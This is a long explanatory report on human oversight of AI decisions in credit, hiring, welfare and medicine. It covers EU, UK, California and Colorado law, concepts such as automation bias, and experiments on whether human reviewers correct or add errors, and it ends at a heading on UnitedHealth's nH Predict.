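# Human oversight of AI decisions: whether it works, what the public wants, and who answers for harm

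## What is human oversight of an AI decision, and what do laws require?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors it, can assess its output and can intervene. Many laws and company policies allow software to influence decisions about credit, jobs, welfare benefits or bail only if a person oversees it in this way.

A woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank runs her application through a scoring program that it licenses from a software company. The program compares her income, debts and payment history with those of earlier borrowers, gives her 540 points out of 1,000 and recommends refusal. A bank employee opens the file, looks at the score and clicks "confirm", and the bank sends her a refusal letter. The software company is the *developer*, the organisation that builds the system. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to make or inform decisions.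 The employee is the *reviewer*, who may accept the program's output or depart from it. Granting the loan despite the recommendation would have been an *override*. The applicant, who had no say in whether the bank used the program, is the *affected person*.

Suppose the program counted a debt she paid off two years ago. The employee could have seen this in her bank statements. Whether the law requires him to check them is a separate question from whether he is likely to.

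His job could also be set up differently. In the example, no decision takes effect until he approves it. The bank could instead let the program send out its own letters while an employee monitors the cases and steps in when something looks wrong. Or it could ask an analyst to check how the program performed overall across a year of decisions, for instance whether it turned down reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from another. An employee approving each decision might notice the paid-off debt, but would almost certainly miss the unequal refusals, because they only show up when many files are compared.

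Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a similar framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. In its real-time layer, people correct or halt single outputs. In its systemic layer, people study the system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it. A compliance layer adds officers who enforce regulations and contracts. They also stress that overseers have the power to intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. An employee who sees only the score lacks that understanding, while one whose manager marks him down for every override has little control, even if he understands the problem.

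Even a reviewer who has both can err in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A rule that makes reviewers less prone to one may make them more prone to the other.

Accountability, moral responsibility and liability for a bad decision are also distinct. *Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences, as the bank must to its regulator. *Moral responsibility* concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what a person knew and could have done. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm. An employee with forty seconds per file may deserve little blame for missing the old debt, while the bank may still owe the applicant money. Or the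 bank may legally owe her nothing but still have to explain itself to the regulator. An *accountability gap* exists when harm has occurred and nobody has to answer for it.

### What the reviewer is there for

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) traces the case for human oversight to an old tension in public administration described by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. Officials who make decisions about individuals, such as judges and social workers, need fixed rules to treat everyone alike, but they also need discretion to respond to particular cases. Algorithms promise accuracy and consistency, but they apply the same rule to unusual and typical cases, and some that governments have used had high error rates or disadvantaged minorities and people on low incomes. Adding a human looks like a way to restore discretion while keeping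 the consistency.

That hope has at least five purposes. Policymakers want fewer errors, as when the reviewer spots the paid-off debt, and less discrimination. They also want respect for the applicant, whom somebody should consider as an individual and not only as a row of data. Green cites the argument that doing justice in an individual case takes human judgement when the decision involves ethics and context, and evidence that people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He also grants that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. Policymakers want a route of appeal, so that the applicant can send proof of repayment to someone who can act on it. Finally, they want a person or body to answer for the result.

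The same act of oversight can serve one of these purposes and fail another. An employee who listens to an applicant for half an hour and then confirms a mistaken refusal has treated her with respect but hasn't corrected the mistake. An employee who overrides the program whenever an applicant's story moves him is responding to individuals, but he reintroduces discrimination if he is more easily moved by people like himself. Appeals help only the applicants who know that something went wrong and have the energy to complain. A signature on a decision identifies someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that the person read the file.

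Whether oversight works depends on what it is for. Gaube and colleagues consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. That standard is sensible for a medical scanner, but it is incomplete for a loan decision unless being refused without a hearing counts as a harm in itself, as many applicants would surely say it does.

### Three ways to write the requirement

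Legislators have mostly not specified which purpose human oversight should serve, but they have specified, in varying degrees, how much human involvement they require. Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about American tools that score defendants or families for risk. He sorted them by the key phrase in each.

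Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. The model is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Kenya and South Africa followed it and prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Québec allow them with protections. Twelve of the twenty give the affected person an express right to have a human review the decision afterwards.

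Green finds this approach the weakest. Read literally, the restriction exempts any decision with human involvement, so an organisation has a reason to add a person who only clicks to approve. The restriction also misses many of the most disputed systems, because judges and child-protection workers already made the final decisions in those. A right to human review after a decision leaves the challenge to the person it has already harmed.

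Another fourteen documents stress human discretion. For example, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, requires specific points for human intervention when a decision is likely to have a high impact, and a human must make the final decision. Similarly, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, when sentencing, provided they use their own discretion in weighing the score. Ten of the fourteen documents concern American risk-scoring tools of this kind. Some of those ten come from the companies and agencies whose tools were under attack, which is a reason to read them partly as reassurance. The fourteen documents establish that a reviewer is allowed to disagree with the machine, but not whether the reviewer has looked at anything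 besides the score.

The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, similarly warned in its GDPR guidance that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has only "rubber-stamped" it. According to Green, the seven documents together seem to require a reviewer who has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the algorithm reaches its output, and weighs all the relevant information without relying on the recommendation. But he objects that none of them defines "meaningful" precisely enough for anyone to tell whether a given review meets the standard.

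Green's counts show the range of approaches better than they show how common each one is, because he found the documents by searching recent legislation, academic articles and news, and a quarter of them concern a few notorious American tools. He doubts that even meaningful review protects people, and wants organisations to justify an algorithm and its human review before using either. Since 2022, legislators have instead kept the human reviewer and tried to define what the reviewer must do.

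### What European Union law demands

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application refused with no human involved. A company may still automate the whole decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

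If the employee who clicks plays a real part in the loan decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant has no right under it to demand a second look. The regulation does not define how much involvement is enough. In 2018, the member states' data protection authorities, acting together as the Article 29 Working Party, issued guidance that the oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the person carrying it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

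The EU's Court of Justice tightened this further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision, if the score determines the outcome in practice.

The EU's AI Act treats the same problem as a matter of product safety. Most of its duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26(2)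 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article requires a human to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where in most uses two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", and requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. The European Parliament had earlier warned, citing experiments, that people may trust a machine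 over their own judgement. The final recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, use the term without that explanation.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty should not fall on the software company, or at least not on it alone. Automation bias arises in the bank employee who reads the score. The software company controls the design of the screen, which contributes to the bias. But psychological research also traces the bias to the employee's motivation and organisation, and the software company has very little influence over those. The duty also requires only awareness of the bias, not a reduction in it, so a paragraph in the user manual and a slide in a training course might well be enough to meet it.

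Enforcement is even harder, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. Once the bank has refused the woman's loan, for example, no one can find out whether she would have repaid it. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will add detail to the Act to refer to current research on the bias, which would at least give courts and regulators a benchmark for judging providers.

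None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. Until December 2027, a loan applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

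### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so the word "meaningful", which Green found mostly in guidance, is now in the statute. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

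The same Act also loosened the restriction. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they want it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Act does not list what makes human involvement meaningful, but ministers may make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or do not qualify.

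California's privacy regulator has specified what counts as human involvement in an automated decision. Its rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A reviewer who looks only at the score does not meet this standard if the file contains other relevant information.

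A business that meets the test therefore does not have to give the notices that the rules require for automated decisions, or let people opt out of them. A business that does not meet it can still avoid offering the opt-out for many decisions if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The rules count lending as a significant decision, but California's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that banks hold under federal financial privacy rules, so a loan applicant may benefit less from the rules than a job applicant would.

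Colorado has gone furthest in defining human review. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024, but it never took effect, and the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The text of the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers any system whose output "materially influences" a decision about lending, housing, employment, education and several other fields. This means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If a score materially influenced a bank's refusal of a loan, the applicant has rights under the act even if an employee approved the refusal.

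One of those rights is to request "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision. The deployer must appoint a reviewer with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors that produced it. The act also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". The EU asks a software company to make overseers aware of automation bias, while Colorado in effect makes the absence of that bias part of the legal definition of a review. Colorado's requirement is much stronger, but it is hard to check, because a reviewer who agrees with the system after careful thought leaves the same record as one who agrees out of habit.

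The right has limits. It arises only after the harm and only on request, which is the arrangement that Green criticised, and the deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Applicants cannot sue under the act; the state's Attorney General alone enforces it, and must usually give a company sixty days to put a violation right. (Separately, the act tells courts how to divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases.)

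The Attorney General must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on how much a reviewer has to do. Under the first draft, which the Colorado Attorney General (2026) filed in August, the reviewer should, wherever feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under whoever did. The draft would also bar senior managers from steering the reviewer, require the company to protect the reviewer from retaliation, and prohibit any automated decision system from assisting in the review.

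The draft was less demanding about the reviewer's work. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its program counted rule violations that an investigation had cleared her of. The program never had that information, so the reviewer must consider her evidence. In another, a shop's program denies a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the program worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. The draft does not require the reviewer to examine the underlying evidence. This is difficult to reconcile with a statute that defines the review partly by its attention to primary evidence. The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, although a reviewer can reverse a decision as thoughtlessly as confirm one.

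The woman with the paid-off debt would probably do better under a neighbouring provision. She could have the bank correct her data and then, under the draft, rerun the decision with the right figures. That might fix the mistake without anyone using much judgement.

These details may change. The Attorney General issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on it on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the hearing on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) argued that parts of the revision still went beyond the statute. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Attorney General's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

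Colorado, California, Britain and the EU describe the reviewer in terms of authority, training, information and attention. None of their definitions requires the reviewer to catch a set share of the program's mistakes.

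## Do human reviewers catch AI errors in experiments?

If the law sets no minimum for how many mistakes a reviewer must catch, it takes experiments to find out whether reviewers catch enough. It isn't obvious how many is enough, because reviewers can also overturn decisions that the AI got right.

Suppose a bank's program makes yes-or-no decisions on loans and an employee reviews every one. Let *e* be the share of cases that the program gets wrong. Let *c* be the share of those errors that the employee corrects, and *f* the share of the program's correct outputs that she spoils by overriding them. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

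*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors she missed and the second is the errors she added. Review helps only if the total is smaller than *e*, which is the same as saying that

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Suppose a bank uses a program that gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. An employee who corrects 40% of the errors removes 40. If she also overrides 5% of the 900 right outputs, she adds 45 errors, and the bank ends up with 105 wrong decisions instead of 100. If she overrides only 2%, she adds 18, and the total falls to 78. The bank couldn't tell these two cases apart by counting only her successful corrections, because she made 40 in both.

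The condition gets harder to meet as the program improves. At a 10% error rate, the employee must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and at 1%, more than 99 times as likely. At a 1% error rate, the employee who brought the errors down to 78 would, with the same override rates, correct four of the program's ten errors and wrongly override about 20 of its 990 right outputs, leaving about 26 errors instead of ten.

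The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they aren't. If a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as a needless biopsy, and a doctor's overrides prevent missed tumours but cause needless biopsies, the ratio she needs at a 1% error rate drops from 99 to about ten. The formula also compares the reviewed program with the program acting alone, whereas a hospital thinking of buying an AI system wants to compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't. Many studies report only the second comparison, and an experiment can look like a success on one and a failure on the other.

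### From mammograms to loan applications

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, and medical researchers later found it in doctors who use decision software. The review *Augmentation or erosion* cites a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

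Radiologists with little experience rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. With *e* at 30%, the formula shows that the inexperienced readers would have turned the AI's 30 errors per hundred images into about 38, and the very experienced ones would have reduced them to about 29. Even the best group in the study would therefore have barely improved on the AI. According to the review, though, the radiologists were responding to supposed AI advice, not to a working product.

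In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen had online workers predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score improved people's predictions, but people who saw it still did worse than the score alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate the algorithm was, or how accurate they were themselves. In response to the score, they raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites this experiment as evidence that a reviewer can introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair.

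Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call it "selective adherence" when people follow advice more readily because it matches a stereotype they already hold. In 2023 they published three experiments run in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert who gave the same advice, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second, with 904 participants, also found no sign of it, but people were more inclined to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more cautious. That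 is plausible, but a single experiment after the scandal cannot separate its effect from the effect of being a civil servant.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran another large experiment, on hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first created a pool of applicants whose real performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers as a stand-in for a job. As a stand-in for a loan, they also played a game in which they received money, saw it triple and chose how much to give back.

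The researchers then trained programs to predict who had done well. A "generic" program used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" program left out gender and nationality. That summer, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided on their own, 474 saw the fair program's grades and 477 saw the generic program's. The researchers told each group what kind of program it had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

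The professionals relied on the discriminatory program as much as on the fair one, but they didn't rely much on either. Even when a program graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the program, whichever one they had.

Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided on their own favoured women over otherwise similar men. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair program, and it turned into discrimination against women among those who used the generic program, which strongly favoured men. Professionals on their own also favoured Germans overall, although Italians tended to prefer Italians. The fair program did not reduce nationality bias, and users of the generic program discriminated against Italian applicants.

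Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and that they overrode the fair program to suit their own preferences. The results only partly support this. The preferences that the professionals had stated beforehand affected their choices as much with a program as without one. The fair program didn't remove people's biases, but it didn't lead them to act on those biases more either.

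The experiment has several other limits. The professionals knew the same six facts about each applicant as the generic program did, so they had little basis for overriding it except their own weighting of those facts, whereas a real recruiter can phone a former employer. The professionals also earned money for picking good performers and lost nothing by discriminating, while gender and nationality made the generic program more accurate at predicting performance (about 92%, against 85% for the fair one, though the researchers had no separate data to test this on). In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override. The same people might therefore behave differently at a bank that punished discrimination.

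In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. This is a small gap, equal to 2.3 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of ten points. The gap was larger for tasks that involved making decisions. But *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that people with AI did better than people without it in 85% of the studies, by a moderate 0.64 standard deviations.

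"Whichever was better" is a demanding standard, since an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better on a new task. But it is often the relevant standard for laws on human oversight. If an agency adds a reviewer because it worries about the software's errors, and the software is more accurate than the reviewer, the meta-analysis gives reason to expect more errors than the software would make alone.

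### Wrong advice from language models

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis predate the chatbots that doctors and recruiters now consult. A chatbot gives reasons in fluent prose rather than just a score or rating, which could help a reviewer spot errors or make a wrong answer more convincing.

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether physicians catch AI errors, in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to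 NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference was 18.3 points for naming the right diagnosis as the most likely one. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three.

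The trial had no group without AI, so it could not show whether flawed advice was worse than none, but other experiments can. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a correct decision far more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved unaided. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues also found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw a visual explanation of the AI's output.

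The same team in Pakistan ran a second trial with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Half of the physicians saw warnings about how far to trust each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. So at least part of the damage seems to come from physicians not knowing when to be suspicious, rather than being unable to work out the right answer.

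In hiring, the closest equivalent to a planted error is a planted bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

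Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the advice was biased, they followed it. For high-status jobs, the probability that a participant chose mostly white candidates was 90% when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates and 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. With a milder bias, modelled on what the researchers had measured in real language models, participants reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly. Even participants who said the recommendations were poor often followed them.

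Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The results are, if anything, slightly worse than that, since people mostly followed the severe bias too. But they had little chance of recognising it, because each participant saw the severely biased AI in only one scenario, and two white candidates on one shortlist don't prove bias. The four main candidates were also equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. The experiment shows how people choose between equally good candidates, which is where much discrimination could happen in practice, but it doesn't show that they would pass over a plainly better applicant.

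These participants followed the AI much more closely than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who mostly ignored theirs. The studies measured reliance differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The European professionals had also written down their own preferences before seeing any advice, knew what kind of program they were using, and had money at stake. The Americans were under time pressure and believed that the study was about whether AI made decisions more efficient. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither experiment was designed to determine which does. Professional status alone probably doesn't explain it, since Wilson and colleagues found no significant effect of experience in hiring.

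Language models make enough errors that researchers can test human reviewers without planting any. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of an AI assistant called CORA with the guideline and textbook passages it cited, and could then change their own answers, for a total of 736 decisions. Accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw CORA's answers to 82.6% afterwards. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

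By the hospital's standard this is a clear success, but as reviewers the physicians added more errors than they corrected. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, and the physicians gave the right answer in 31 of those. They gave the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases CORA got right. They therefore made 128 errors with CORA, compared with 215 on their own and 92 for CORA alone.

| | AI error rate | AI errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Ratio achieved | Ratio needed | Error rate after review |
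|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, little experience | 30% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 38% |
| Radiologists, moderate experience | 30% | 25% | 19% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 36% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 29% |
| Physicians in Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 3.2 | 7.0 | 17% |

The physicians in the last row were better at telling right outputs from wrong ones than any of the radiologists. Their review still made the results worse than CORA's alone, because CORA was a better system than the simulated one.

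Most of these errors came from failing to take CORA's right advice, not from automation bias. In 61 cases, physicians started with a wrong answer, saw the right one from CORA and still got it wrong. In 17, they abandoned a correct answer for CORA's wrong one, and in the remaining six, they had agreed with CORA's right answer but then changed to a wrong one. Physicians weren't especially stubborn. When they disagreed with CORA and one of the two was right, they accepted wrong advice about 35% of the time and failed to take right advice about 36% of the time. The second mistake did more damage because CORA was right more often. Susanne Gaube and others similarly conclude, in a 2024 paper on medical imaging which In-Mind lists, that relying too little on AI does more harm than relying too much.

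The citations had mixed effects. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of its sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer when it doesn't. But these numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations experimentally, so something else about those questions may have misled the physicians.

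### Experiments in which review helped

Whether a trial's results are encouraging depends heavily on what it compares. Many recent trials found that doctors do better with a language model than without one. These trials deserve the same attention as the ones with planted errors.

In 2024, in the first prominent trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the physicians, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than those without it.

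Later trials found more benefit from AI. In a second trial, Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about treatment and care, although the doctors took longer. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But in both trials, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium*. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the benefits may be larger when doctors are trained in AI or the AI is part of a structured collaboration, which could explain why the first trial found so little benefit.

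A more extreme example comes from the crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI model's help. The help corrected 477 errors and made 32 readings worse. The pathologist adopted a wrong answer from the model in only 12 of those 32, so automation bias doesn't seem to have been a serious problem. But the model was wrong in only 120 cases, or 2.3%. To improve on it, a reviewer would have had to be more than about 43 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The pathologists with AI were right about 91% of the time, compared with about 98% for the model alone. The trial supports giving pathologists the model, but not the idea that the pathologists made the model safer, at least on these slides.

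Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. In one of the experiments they describe, people alone identified 81% of bird images and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached 90%. In a similar task with fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. People who know birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one, but those who can barely spot a fake review have no good basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

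This seems to apply to me­dical experience as well, but only up to a point.

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than beginners did. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Less experienced clinicians may therefore benefit most from AI advice but also be the least able to reject it when it is wrong.

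People also defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify independently, according to evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In the loan example, a reviewer can use the bank statement to confirm that the debt was paid off, but can't easily check a prediction that the applicant will default in three years.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on cases that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a crucial test.

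They also ran a randomised trial in which 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The physicians did better with AI, but still worse than leading models alone. Many barely used it, and those who did use it averaged fewer than two rounds of messages. They often left out good recommendations it had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 actually did, which shows that they knew things the AI had missed.

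### How far the results carry over to trained staff

Many participants in the experiments were not professionals, or were professionals doing an unfamiliar task for a few euros. This is a bigger problem for some studies than others. Green and Chen's online workers had never set bail, and most of Wilson and colleagues' participants had little or no experience of hiring. But wrong advice also swayed radiologists reading mammograms and physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in the weaknesses of language models.

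The experiments' high error rates are a more serious problem. The simulated mammography system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the planted errors in Pakistan affected half the cases. Few organisations would knowingly use a system that bad. Staff who see an error only once in several hundred cases may pay less attention than participants who see one every few minutes, and so catch a smaller share of errors. With fewer errors to correct, they would also need a much higher ratio of corrections to spoiled outputs. That ratio rises as models improve. The physicians used a version of CORA that ran on Llama 4, but with GPT-5 it answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly, which would raise the ratio a reviewer needs from 7 to about 13.

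Real staff also have some advantages over reviewers in experiments. Chanda and colleagues told their physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks, and written cases leave out the patient, who can answer questions. A loan officer can ask for a missing document. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff at an American child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. An experiment that gives the reviewer only what the AI has seen removes one of the best reasons for having a reviewer, their access to other information. But it also spares them the backlog of files and the pressure from managers to clear it quickly.

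Better evidence on recruiters is hard to get. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the résumé study, told the University of Washington that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns. *Better Together* (2025) comes closer to real hiring than most studies. Its researchers advertised real engineering jobs and randomly assigned 1,108 candidates who had completed an AI interview to recruiters who either saw the AI's report or didn't. The managers who interviewed the shortlisted candidates didn't know which group each candidate came from. This design can show whether the report helps recruiters choose, but not whether they would notice a wrong report, because the researchers didn't plant any errors.

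Some evidence also comes from managers who override a hiring test in their ordinary work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 service-sector firms in 2018 and found that where managers appeared to make more exceptions to the test's recommendations, the people hired did worse on average. These managers had information and a motive that laboratory participants lack, because they had met the applicants and would have to work with whomever they hired. The finding is a correlation, and managers may make more exceptions where good applicants are scarce. But it is what one would expect if managers overrode more good recommendations than bad ones.

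## What has happened where human oversight was put into practice?

In most experiments, the researchers know which outputs are wrong, often because they planted the errors. An insurer or a tax office usually doesn't, and can't count how many mistakes its reviewers caught, so the evidence from daily use comes from appeals, lawsuits, official inquiries and a few medical studies in which the correct answer became known later.

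### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

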